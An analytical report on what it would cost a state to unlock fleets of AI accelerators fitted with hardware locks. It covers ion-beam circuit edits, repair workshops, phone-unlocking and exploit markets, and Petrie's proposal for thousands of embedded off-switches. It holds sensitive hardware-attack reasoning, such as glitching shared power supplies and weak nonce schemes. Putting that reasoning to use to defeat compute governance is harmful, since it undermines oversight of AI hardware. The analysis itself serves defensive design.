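| 95% yield | 3.5 years | 526 | $16 million |
| 50% yield | 6.7 years | 10,000 | $300 million |
| 50 stations | 10 months | 2,500 | $75 million |
| 2,000 hours a year (one shift) | 12.5 years | 2,500 | $75 million |

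The time needed depends mostly on the hours spent per chip, and the cost depends mostly on the yield. At a yield of y, the attacker ruins an average of (1 − y)/y chips for each one that works. At $30,000 per chip, ruined chips alone add $7,500 to the cost of each further device at 80% yield and $30,000 at 50%.

Waiting also costs the attacker money. If all the chips arrive locked and the attacker works through them in turn, the average chip sits idle for half of T, or 2.1 years in the example, while newer models come to outperform it. A restriction that takes effect later, for instance when a licence expires, costs the attacker much less, because each chip can keep working until its turn to be modified.

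### What repair workshops already do

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen small companies in China that repair Nvidia chips the United States has banned from sale there, mainly the H100. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace them. One Shenzhen firm had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each. A second firm repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original selling price.

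At 700 a month, the two firms together would need a little over 14 months to handle 10,000 chips. If the other ten or so companies each matched the smaller firm, all of them together could do it in under four months. At the first firm's prices, the work would cost $14 million to $28 million. The monthly rates are the firms' own maximum figures, and some of the jobs they count are as simple as repairing a fan.

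The workshops test software, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. The larger firm also has a test room for 256 servers that imitates a customer's data centre. If each server holds eight GPUs, the room can hold about 2,000 GPUs at a time. Anyone who modifies a fleet would need something similar, because a chip that passes a quick check may still fail under load.

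The demand for repairs suggests that customers find it economical to use restricted Nvidia products without official support, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that doing so was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

The Reuters account does not show any workshop altering the circuits inside a processor. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, explain why that is different work from modifying a circuit board. The features an attacker has to change on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip. A board has tens to thousands of parts, whereas a chip may have more than a billion transistors, and the attacker has to work out which ones to change.

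A workshop that replaces parts on accelerator boards could probably also fit a mod chip like those sold for consoles, or swap a separate security chip for a substitute. Harrison and his co-authors recommend that chips authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange, so that an attacker gains nothing from access to the board and has to go inside a chip. This works only for connections that can carry encrypted data, which a voltage supply cannot. They therefore count fault injection as an attack on the board, since it leaves the chip itself unaltered. For the same reason, a good repair workshop could carry out the glitch that extracted keys from AMD's server processors.

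### Editing a circuit with an ion beam

Chip companies use FIB machines to edit the circuits of a faulty prototype and test a correction before paying for a new production run. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), an application note from a commercial laboratory, reports successful edits on 7-nanometre chips, although many experts thought the technique had stopped being feasible below 20 nanometres. An edit takes hours and costs "hundreds or thousands of dollars", whereas a corrected production run would take six to eight weeks and cost $5 million to $10 million.

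EAG Laboratories also says that once an edit works on one prototype, a laboratory can repeat it on hundreds more for testing and for customers. EAG sells this service and has reason to stress what it can do, but its evidence supports only hundreds of copies, well short of a fleet of 10,000.

Three things slow the operator down or lower the yield:

- **Size of the hole.** The smallest hole EAG Laboratories could make in 2020 was 100 nanometres across and about 20 times as deep. For most 20- and 28-nanometre designs that is already too wide to reach the target directly, so the operator needs specialised techniques. An edit is possible on the newest chips only if the layout leaves enough clear space around the target. Thermo Fisher, which makes FIB machines, advertises a resolution of 2.5 nanometres for its most advanced model, but that figure describes how sharp the image is, and the holes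 are much wider.
- **Damage from the beam.** A weaker beam harms delicate circuits less. According to an interview with the toolmaker in Electronic Design, the newest machines can work at 0.33 picoamperes, where many others use 1.2. If each ion removes about the same amount of material, the gentler beam takes between three and four times as long to make the same cut.
- **Skill.** Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, warns newcomers that not even experts succeed every time, and that becoming one takes time and practice. Akerson works for Thermo Fisher, which would benefit from making the work sound easy. EAG Laboratories adds that the machines are not fully automatic and that much depends on the operator's experience.

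A successful edit can also change how the surrounding circuit behaves. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* tested a method that uses a low-energy beam and then a high-energy beam, and found only a minor shift in behaviour. The paper includes an edit on a 7-nanometre chip.

Prototype laboratories work from the designer's layout files, which show where every wire runs. An attacker has to reconstruct the layout or steal it, as the intruders at Nvidia may have done for some of its designs. The attacker can reuse the layout but has to repeat the cuts on every chip, which is why *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of repeated security blocks that an attacker would have to edit one by one.

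### The Raspberry Pi challenge

The most detailed public figures for ion-beam work come from a prize contest. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, launched the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024. The chip checks signatures when it starts and has detectors for sudden voltage changes. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries succeeded, and the company paid each the full $20,000.

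Only one winner used an ion beam. Two others interfered with the chip's power supply, and one of them, Marius Muench, described his entry as a project of several months with many dead ends. The fourth, Kévin Courdesses, ground away part of the package and got past the voltage detectors with laser equipment he built himself. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), home-made systems like his have brought the price of a laser rig below €1,000. *Security through Transparency*, a conference paper on the contest, describes the ion-beam method and five attacks that use voltage, electromagnetic pulses or lasers.

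For the price of one FIB machine, an attacker could equip hundreds of stations for laser or voltage attacks. Raspberry Pi later said it had overestimated how well its voltage detectors worked, as well as the cost and difficulty of laser attacks.

#### Reading the memory with an ion beam

The ion-beam entry came from the security company IOActive. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, explain that the RP2350 stores its secrets in antifuses, tiny elements that become permanently conductive when the chip writes to them. Vendors had claimed that nobody could physically read such memory, because the change is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope. Cutting out each bit of a 256-bit key to examine it under a stronger microscope would have cost more than half a million dollars.

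Zonenberg and his team instead scanned the exposed memory with the ion beam, which charges written and unwritten bits differently, so they appear light or dark. They needed two sample chips and about three days to work out the memory's layout. After that, the attack took one day of preparation and a few hours on the machine, and needed only one target chip.

A FIB system costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run. A university laboratory rents one out for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for a trained operator. Four hours at those rates would cost $1,460, not counting the day of preparation. The team had therefore cut the machine cost of reading a key by a factor of several hundred.

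The result has two large limits for a fleet of accelerators. The attack destroys the chip, so the key is useful only if other chips share it. The RP2350 is also a simple 40-nanometre chip, and the team read its memory without editing a circuit. The method merges each pair of neighbouring bits, so Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" shown that the data could be read. Storing each bit beside its opposite defeats the method in its present form.

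Informal estimates in online discussions about AI chips put a circuit edit at under an hour of beam time and under $1,000 per chip. Their preparation time comes from the RP2350 work, and they are not based on any published attempt to edit an accelerator. At the same university rates, the 20 hours in the example would cost $7,300 per chip. With an 80% yield, that is about $9,100 for each working chip, or $16,600 including the cost of the ruined chips. A rented university machine might also be unable to edit a leading-edge chip.

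### Getting to the circuits of an accelerator

Layers of metal wiring cover the front of a modern processor. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (2011) called it virtually impossible to reach the transistors through ten or more layers, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the number of layers is still increasing. Operators therefore often work from the back, which is plain silicon. Large processors usually sit face down in their package, so the back faces up. The operator thins the silicon and cuts down to the transistors. EAG Laboratories says this is frequently the most effective approach.

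In an AI accelerator, the processor shares its package with stacks of memory chips. In *Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, a roadmap for chip failure analysis, Zhang of Nvidia writes that such complex packaging makes it difficult to prepare one die without damaging the other components. For the attacker, this mainly lowers the yield, because cracking a memory stack can ruin the whole accelerator even if the edit itself was perfect.

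The processor's heat also escapes through its back, and an H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so after the edit the attacker has to restore good contact between the thinned silicon and the cooler. Edited prototypes only have to last through tests and demonstrations, and there seems to be no public record of how edited chips hold up after months at full power. If many fail later, the true yield is lower than what the attacker measures in the workshop.

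Future chips may be harder to edit from the back, because manufacturers are starting to put the power wiring there. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* says that thinning the silicon on these chips would destroy the power connections. The same announcement promotes a machine meant to open a small window instead. Chip companies need to repair their own prototypes, which gives toolmakers a steady market, so an attacker can expect better equipment as circuits shrink. Accelerators already sold without back-side power will get easier to edit as the tools improve.

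### What a state gains from more stations

A state can shorten the work by buying machines. Suppose each station costs $2 million, since equipment for the newest chips probably costs more than IOActive's, and a year of one accelerator's computing is worth $10,000. The other inputs are the same as in the first example.

| Stations | Cost of stations | Time | Average wait per chip | Value of computing lost to waiting |
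|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 million | 4.2 years | 25 months | $208 million |
| 32 | $64 million | 16 months | 8 months | $65 million |
| 50 | $100 million | 10 months | 5 months | $42 million |
| 100 | $200 million | 5 months | 2.5 months | $21 million |

The sum of the two costs is lowest at about 32 stations. Going from 10 to 32 stations costs $44 million and saves $143 million of computing, but going from 50 to 100 costs $100 million and saves only $21 million. A state that values the computing more highly, or expects to process several fleets, would buy more stations.

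Buying more stations doesn't reduce the 2,500 ruined chips, and may well increase that number. If each operator minds one machine and works 1,800 hours a year, ten stations need 33 operators and 50 need 167. A state that has to train most of them quickly should expect more mistakes. If the yield fell from 80% to 60%, 50 stations would take 13 months, still far less time than ten stations would, but they would ruin about 6,700 chips instead of 2,500. The extra ruined chips would cost $125 million, more than the 50 machines.

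Preparation can also become the bottleneck. If each edit needs eight hours of preparation at a separate bench and four hours on the beam, ten FIB machines could finish all 12,500 chips in ten months, but preparation would take 100,000 bench hours. Completing that work in the same period would require 60 benches working one shift a day. The formula has to be applied to each step because the slowest step limits the overall rate.

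## The trade in phone-unlocking tools and exploits

More machines help a state repeat an attack faster, but someone has to find the attack first. A state without the right specialists can buy the attack, get it from an ally or steal it. The trade in phone-unlocking tools shows how an attack becomes a product. Some prices are on record because police forces buy these tools with public money.

### What it costs to open a seized phone

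After the 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a consultant reportedly charged $900,000 to unlock the gunman's iPhone, according to GCN (2018), a magazine for government technology staff. By 2018, the Atlanta company Grayshift was selling police a box named GrayKey that did the same job for as little as $50 a phone. GrayKey cost $15,000 for 300 uses, according to Reisinger (2018), *A Former Apple Security Engineer’s Company Will Unlock Your iPhone X*. Grayshift's main rival, the Israeli company Cellebrite, charged $5,000 a phone and mostly required police to send the phone to its premises, according to Malwarebytes' *GrayKey iPhone unlocker poses serious security concerns*.

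| Year | What the customer bought | Price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A consultant's work on one iPhone | $900,000 (reported) | $900,000 |
| 2018 | Unlocking by Cellebrite | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2018 | GrayKey licence for 300 phones | $15,000 | $50 |
| 2018 | GrayKey licence without a limit | $30,000 | $30 if the customer opens 1,000 |
| 2023 | GrayKey licence with 30 unlocks | Almost $11,000 | About $370 |

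The last row comes from Fairfield Township records quoted in iMore's *Documents reveal exactly how much iPhone hacking tool GrayKey costs law enforcement*. The comparison with 2018 exaggerates the price rise, because the 2023 licence also covered unlimited data extraction from phones whose passcode the police already knew. The township paid another $300 for each employee trained to use the tool, which suggests that users need little of the discoverer's skill.

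GrayKey's 300-phone limit was a commercial choice, since opening one more phone would have cost Grayshift almost nothing. Malwarebytes' *For $15,000, GrayKey promises to crack iPhone passcodes for police* (2018) explained that the box needed an internet connection, which enforced the limit and tied the box to one network. Grayshift had in effect added an exploitation cost to an attack that had almost none. Such a limit lets a seller spread the cost of discovery over many customers. A thousand licences at $15,000 would bring in $15 million, which would pay for a lot of further research.

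Cellebrite protected its method by keeping it in the laboratory. 9to5Mac reported that Cellebrite's kit for customers could not unlock iPhones, and that the company wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with the messaging service Signal, when outsiders took Cellebrite's software apart and found a way to block it. Customers had to send the phone in and pay about $4,000. With either company, the customer gets an unlocked phone but never learns the method, so the smartcard evaluators' assumption that a discoverer shares everything does not hold here.

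### Repairs and secrecy

Apple can fix a flaw in an update, but a phone in a police evidence room will normally not install it, so the police can keep the phone until somebody finds a way in. Fixes therefore hurt the unlocking companies mainly on phones seized later. Grayshift raised its price to $18,000 in 2020 because iPhone flaws had become harder to find, according to TechNadu's *‘GrayShift’ Is Now Selling a Mobile Version of Its iPhone Unlocker Tool*. In April 2024, Cellebrite could not open a large share of the modern iPhones then in use, as 404 Media's *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock* reported. Cellebrite (2026) claimed to support the iPhone 17 and iOS 26, then the newest, though "support" may mean less than full access.

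In 2024, Apple introduced a defence to help protect iPhones already in police hands without a further update. An iPhone that nobody has unlocked for 72 hours now restarts itself. After a restart, most of the keys to its data are unavailable until the owner enters the passcode. Once the owner has done so, more of the data stays accessible even while the screen is locked, which makes the phone easier to break into with unlocking tools.

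The unlocking companies took about two years to respond publicly to restart timers. TechSpot's *New GrayKey feature lets police stop seized iPhones from becoming harder* (2026) reported that Magnet Forensics, which now develops GrayKey, has a device called GrayKey Preserve and a new mode for the existing box, both meant to stop a seized iPhone from becoming harder to open after a restart. A company employee said in a leaked training video that this works even if the battery runs out. Origo's *Már a lezárt iPhone sem tartja távol a rendőröket* (2026) pointed out that neither the method nor the list of compatible phones is public. Cellebrite's spring release also included a feature for dealing with such timers.

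A leaked Cellebrite document describes another new product as "more resilient to Apple's OS changes". *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) relays the claim that the product uses a dedicated appliance with a range of about eight metres. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these claims. If the product is as resilient as described, Cellebrite has found a route that Apple's updates close less often, so it would have to pay for new discoveries less often.

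Secrecy about phone-unlocking tools delays repairs to the flaws they exploit. Cellebrite asks the agencies that buy its tools to keep the technology and their use of it secret, according to Techdirt's *Despite everyone knowing Cellebrite devices can be used to break into locked* (2023). In a training video quoted by AppleInsider, a senior employee asks officers to keep the method "as hush hush as possible" and worries that techniques could leak through court testimony. A defendant's lawyer who learned how the police unlocked a phone could tell Apple.

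### What exploit prices measure

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments, and some publish the prices they offer. A "full chain" combines all the exploits needed to take over a device, and a "zero-click" attack needs no action by the victim.

| Date | Broker | Highest advertised offer |
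|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for a fully patched iPhone or iPad |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain, $2 million for an iPhone one |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for a full chain on Android or iPhone |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for a full chain on Android or iPhone |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, $9 million if it works by text message |

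*How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports the 2016 offer, which was three times Zerodium's previous one. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports the Crowdfense and Operation Zero figures.

Brokers' advertised prices are offers, and nobody knows how often a broker pays the full amount. Crowdfense's payouts start at $10,000. *Exploit sellers say there are more iPhone hacks on the market* (Vice, 2019) reports that one buyer had begun refusing some iPhone exploits because there were so many, and that Crowdfense's director said not all of them were good enough for intelligence work. Zerodium's price for Android exploits passed its price for iPhone exploits for the first time that year, possibly because Android's security was improving, according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price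 than ever before* (2019).

Much of the price is for secrecy. *Edge Under Siege*, an analysis by the security company TrendAI, lists Zerodium's last known prices, including the $2.5 million for Android, and compares Crowdfense's prices with the prizes at TrendAI's own hacking contests. A full chain against a phone wins $150,000 to $250,000 in a contest, where the organiser reports the flaw to the maker, and $5 million to $7 million from Crowdfense, where the flaw stays unrepaired. For home routers, Crowdfense pays only two to five times as much as the contests. TrendAI has an interest in portraying its own programme as the ethical one, but the prices on both sides are public.

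A broker's price is also a poor measure of what it cost to find the flaw, because a researcher who finds one in a week can charge as much as one who needed a year. It is more useful as a ceiling on the identification cost, since a state that can buy a working exploit for $7 million has no need to spend $20 million looking for one. The price covers the whole class of device. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a way into Cisco or Fortinet equipment, and TrendAI notes that attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of victims, which works out to less than $1,000 per victim.

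On criminal markets too, each buyer pays less for an exploit when the seller admits more buyers, the Russian security company BI.ZONE told CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Exploits for known flaws in web software cost $500 to $10,000 on these markets, and the zero-days BI.ZONE described start at $50,000.

AI tools may be shortening the time an exploit stays exclusive. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), d'Antoine, who writes for an offensive-security firm, argues that any flaw in heavily studied software is already halfway to public knowledge because AI systems are searching the same code. Monthly disclosures of flaws doubled between January and August 2026, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), but attackers also used more zero-days, 11 a month against 8 in 2025. BI.ZONE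 looked at advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026, and 77% of those it could check still had no matching public description by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Some of the advertisements may have been fraudulent, so 77% is probably too high. A shorter exploit lifetime matters less to someone unlocking their own accelerators, who can decline the update that would fix the flaw.

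### How states obtain breaks

States can buy exploits from brokers. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, sells to institutional clients, and the Russian firm Operation Zero says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. China once had open buying programmes too. TrendAI found an archived price list from one, the Nvwa Project, which was advertising for flaws in 2020. TrendAI says recent regulatory changes have since hidden most such programmes from public view. Current Chinese prices are therefore largely unknown.

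States can also obtain another state's tools through an insider. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025), *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its leader the same day, saying the firm had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Nextgov's *Treasury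 sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

The case is a rare record of an actual sale. Williams sold the eight components to the broker for up to $4 million, an average of at most $500,000 each. He admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, so the broker paid far less than the components were worth to the company that developed them. The contracts also promised further payments for continuing support, so even buyers of software want help from someone who understands it.

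Allies also share the cost of discovery. Trenchant could sell its tools only to the US government and "select allies", so several governments were paying for the same research. The judge noted that the theft harmed the intelligence communities of both the United States and Australia. Sharing inside one state is harder to observe. TrendAI examined data from a hacker's workstation that became public in 2025 and judged that its owner was probably aligned with China. The machine held attack tools matching those of a separately tracked group, which could mean that the groups share tools or are the same people.

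### Whether hardware breaks trade the same way

Every priced entry in the Crowdfense and Zerodium lists that TrendAI reproduces is a software exploit, including the entries for routers and firewalls. A software exploit is a file, and Williams delivered his by encrypted transfer. A fleet-wide key would be just as easy to sell because it is also a small amount of data. The HDCP master matrix, for example, fit on a public web page.

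A physical procedure is harder to hand over. NCC Group had Roche's long report on the YubiKey attack and still had not recovered a secret key after two weeks. Someone who bought a plan for editing an accelerator's circuits would need ion-beam machines, trained operators and chips to practise on, and would probably want the seller's staff to come and teach them.

Sellers of hardware attacks have built the difficult part into devices, such as unloopers for DirecTV cards and mod chips for consoles, that customers could use without knowing why a particular voltage drop worked. Fault injection can be sold this way, but an ion-beam edit needs an operator, so a seller would have to offer it as a service, as Cellebrite did with phone unlocking. At Cellebrite's 2018 price of $5,000, unlocking 10,000 accelerators would cost $50 million, a sixth of the chips' price at $30,000 each. An ion-beam edit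 could cost more or less, but a fee of $5,000 per chip would not deter an owner who wanted the computing power.

Selling a service also avoids an old problem in the exploit trade. d'Antoine points out that customers cannot inspect an exploit before they pay, because seeing it would mean having it. To prove that the service works, a seller who can unlock accelerators only has to unlock one chip that the customer supplies and hand it back.

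The price lists and contest prizes that TrendAI collected do not mention AI accelerators. The closest public offer is a driver that Lapsus$ advertised for $1 million to remove the mining limit on Nvidia's gaming cards. The lists cover only what brokers advertise, so a state could have privately bought an attack on an AI chip without it appearing there. There has also been little to sell, because most of the proposed locks on AI chips do not exist yet.

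If they did, a state that had broken one would have reasons to keep the method to itself. Every extra user raises the chance that the maker finds out. The maker could then correct the next production run or refuse to renew licences, and governments could stop deliveries. These risks are greatest for a state that still hopes to import more chips. An ally with 10,000 unlocked accelerators is also a competitor. The state could instead unlock the ally's chips for a fee without sharing the method, as Cellebrite did with phones.

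A secret that more people know is also easier to steal, as the Williams case shows. A physical attack gives the state that holds it some protection against this, because an insider who copied the instructions for editing a chip would be selling only part of what the buyer needed.

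## A proposal for thousands of off-switches in each AI chip

A state that has a working attack on an accelerator still has to carry it out on every chip it wants to use. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie proposes making that repetition as slow and risky as possible by building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each accelerator. Each block controls a small part of the chip's work and stops that part unless someone outside the chip keeps giving permission.

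### How a block counts permission

No "off" signal can reach a chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. The blocks therefore work like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs that nonce with its private key and sends back the signature, which serves as the licence.
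3. The block checks that the signature is genuine and matches its own nonce. If so, it adds a set amount to a counter, the usage allowance.
4. The allowance drops by one with each operation the block lets through. At zero, the block stops.

The allowance also starts from zero whenever the owner switches the chip on.

A block can control a very simple operation. Petrie's example is a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switch stopped, the chip would produce wrong results. Every route for data and arithmetic has to pass through several blocks. Otherwise, a programmer could write software that used only the unguarded routes, and it would work on every chip.

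The nonce stops an owner from using an old licence again. Suppose a million chips with 1,000 blocks each renew twice a day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 3.7 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own total is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in multiplication, but the difference doesn't matter.)

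The block holds only the authoriser's public key, which the factory fixes in the chip's wiring. This key can check signatures but not produce them, so an attacker would gain nothing from the kind of side-channel recording that copied a YubiKey, or from reading the whole chip under a microscope, and has to alter the circuit instead.

Each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, which may worry operators of data centres cut off from outside networks for security. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work.

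### Whether 40,000 transistors are enough

Petrie estimates the size of a block from a published circuit that handles elliptic-curve signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. The remaining 4,000 or so have to hold a random number generator, which needs only about 70, as well as the counter, the logic that the block controls and any protection against glitches. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

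In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari writes that this budget "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, random masking and arithmetic that always takes the same time. Smartcard makers have found that such protections require chip area, power and design effort.

Part of this objection does not apply to Petrie's main design, whose blocks check signatures with a public key and so hold no secrets for masking or constant timing to protect. Glitch detectors are still necessary, because a glitch could make a block accept a false licence. But space alone is unlikely to rule them out. Even if every block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100.

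### Multiplying the odds

Suppose unlocking a chip takes 1,000 edits with a focused ion beam, and each edit independently has a probability p of working without damaging the chip. The share of chips on which all the edits work is then p¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Success rate per edit | Chips on which all 1,000 edits work | Chips needed to unlock 10,000 | Cost of ruined chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 90% | 11,100 | $32 million |
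| 0.999 | 37% | 27,200 | $516 million |
| 0.99 | 4 in 100,000 | 232 million | $7 trillion |

Petrie gives no success rate for an edit, so the rates here are only illustrative. The main attacker he considers, a clandestine project with $1 billion, would probably fail if 0.999 of its edits succeeded. It would lose $516 million in ruined chips and need about 17 million edits, including edits on chips it later ruined. That leaves $28 per edit, which would pay for less than five minutes of machine and operator time at a university laboratory. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, the attacker would unlock only 37% of the chips even at a success rate of 0.9999.

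The calculation assumes that every failed edit ruins the chip. If a failed edit leaves the block locked but undamaged, the operator can try again and loses only time. Petrie therefore wants the security transistors placed right next to those that do the chip's work, so that a mistake is likely to destroy both.

It also assumes that the attacker has to beat every block. Petrie says so in his introduction, but later says that an attacker would have to disable the majority. Chip makers often sell processors with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker could do the same with cores whose blocks stayed locked or whose edits went wrong. If a chip could still work with up to 15 of its 1,000 blocks locked, a success rate of 0.99 per block would unlock about 95% of chips instead of 4 in 100,000. The blocks therefore protect much better if they guard something that the whole chip depends on,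 such as its main data routes, than if each guards one of many identical cores.

### When the blocks fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if success against one block does not help against the next. But a thousand copies of the same circuit share its flaws. If a flaw lets one block accept a malformed licence, the same licence will work on all of them, and the attack will be as easy to repeat as the USB attack on the Nintendo Switch.

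Let q be the chance that an attacker finds such a common flaw, and n the number of blocks. The chance of unlocking any given chip is then

**q + (1 − q)pⁿ**

With 1,000 blocks and a success rate of 0.99, the second term is close to zero. If q is 5%, the result is about 5% with either 1,000 or 10,000 blocks. If the flaw exists, it compromises the entire fleet.

The authoriser's private key is another common point. Nothing on the chip reveals it, but anyone who steals it can sign licences for every block that holds the matching public key. Since the factory fixed the public key in the wiring, nobody can replace it on chips already sold. Petrie suggests splitting the signing power among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage only if a thief cannot steal them all from the same place.

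#### One power supply

Petrie argues that voltage glitching would be hard because the attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits. But those circuits share a power supply, so one voltage drop can reach all of them. The attacker also doesn't have to succeed on all of them at once, because a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the attacker tries again on the others.

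If each drop has a 1% chance of making each locked block accept a false licence, and the drops do not reset the chip, about ten of the 1,000 blocks would open on the first attempt. Opening all of them would take about 750 attempts on average. At three seconds per attempt, roughly the pace of the glitch attack on AMD's processors, that is less than 40 minutes.

Petrie proposes two defences. The first is for each block to make its checks at random moments, so that fewer blocks are vulnerable to any one drop. If that cut the probability from 1% to 0.01%, the attack would take about 62 hours, which is still practical for a machine that runs unattended. The second, stronger defence is a detector in each block that resets the allowance when it senses a glitch. Each new attempt would then undo the earlier successes, so the attacker would have to open all the blocks at the same time, and the chance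 of success would again be the product of the blocks' individual probabilities. Ansari's doubt about the transistor budget matters most for the detectors, because without them the large number of blocks gives little protection against glitches.

#### Blocks of different designs

Petrie recommends mixing several types of block so that no single flaw defeats them all. If two types each have a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. Each type needs enough blocks to disable the chip on its own, or the attacker can ignore that type.

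Some blocks could avoid random numbers by building each nonce from a serial number and a count of licences used. They would burn an antifuse after each licence to advance the count. But burning an antifuse takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably draw from one shared circuit. An attacker who disabled that circuit would stop the count, and an old licence would then work forever. Petrie acknowledges that the voltage source may be vulnerable.

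Other blocks could use AES, each with its own secret key, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. This would bring back the risk of secret extraction, although an attacker would have to extract each key separately. These blocks would also need the masking that Ansari describes.

The last type uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. The nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence has to state their values. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half of the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one per second. This assumes that 25 of the 50 bits are unknown each time. An owner who can request a new nonce after every wrong guess will sometimes get one that selects mostly known bits, which lowers the average to about 1.8 million guesses, or three weeks. Breaking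 this weak type does not unlock the chip, since the owner must still defeat the other types, but it adds less protection than its designer expects.

### An enclosure and a separate processor

Protections that work in completely different ways are less likely to share a flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system called FlexHEG with two main parts. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks that its use follows agreed rules, and a tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both chips. If the accelerator also had Petrie's security blocks, an attacker would face three different kinds of protection.

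#### The enclosure

In one design, a fine conductor winds through the enclosure's walls, and a sensor measures the conductor's electrical properties. Drilling through a wall changes the reading. A battery keeps the sensor working when someone unplugs the machine. If the sensor detects an intrusion, it can erase the chip's keys or destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging a capacitor into it or igniting a thin layer of reactive metal powder on its surface.

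An enclosure that destroys its contents mainly raises the exploitation cost. The attacker loses a $30,000 accelerator with each mistake and has to open a new enclosure for every chip or group of chips. Learning how to open one also uses up samples, which adds to the identification cost.

There is little evidence of how high these costs would be. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers publish little about how they work. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) write that it is unclear whether states can open the best enclosures and how much each additional device would cost them. The cost of each additional device matters most to a designer protecting thousands of chips.

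Instead of relying on a battery, the enclosure could derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in its own wall. Drilling would change the wall and destroy the key, which the chip might need to decrypt its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who gets one decrypted copy of the firmware can use it on every device, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. The firmware would therefore be a secret shared by the whole fleet, even though each enclosure has its own key.

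An enclosure that holds several accelerators is quicker to design but cheaper to attack per accelerator. If opening an enclosure costs $40,000, an attacker pays that much per accelerator when each has its own enclosure, but only $5,000 when eight share one. Accelerators also fail often, and technicians would have to open the shared enclosure to replace one.

Heat is the main engineering problem. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper lid two centimetres thick, carrying 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres, would be 42°C hotter inside than outside. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would run at 62°C, which is acceptable, but a real lid would also have to contain the sensors and make good contact with the chip. Air cooling needs openings, although metal foam could let air through without leaving a straight path for tools. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)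 lists cooling and the fast connections between chips as unsolved problems, since both have to cross the enclosure's wall.

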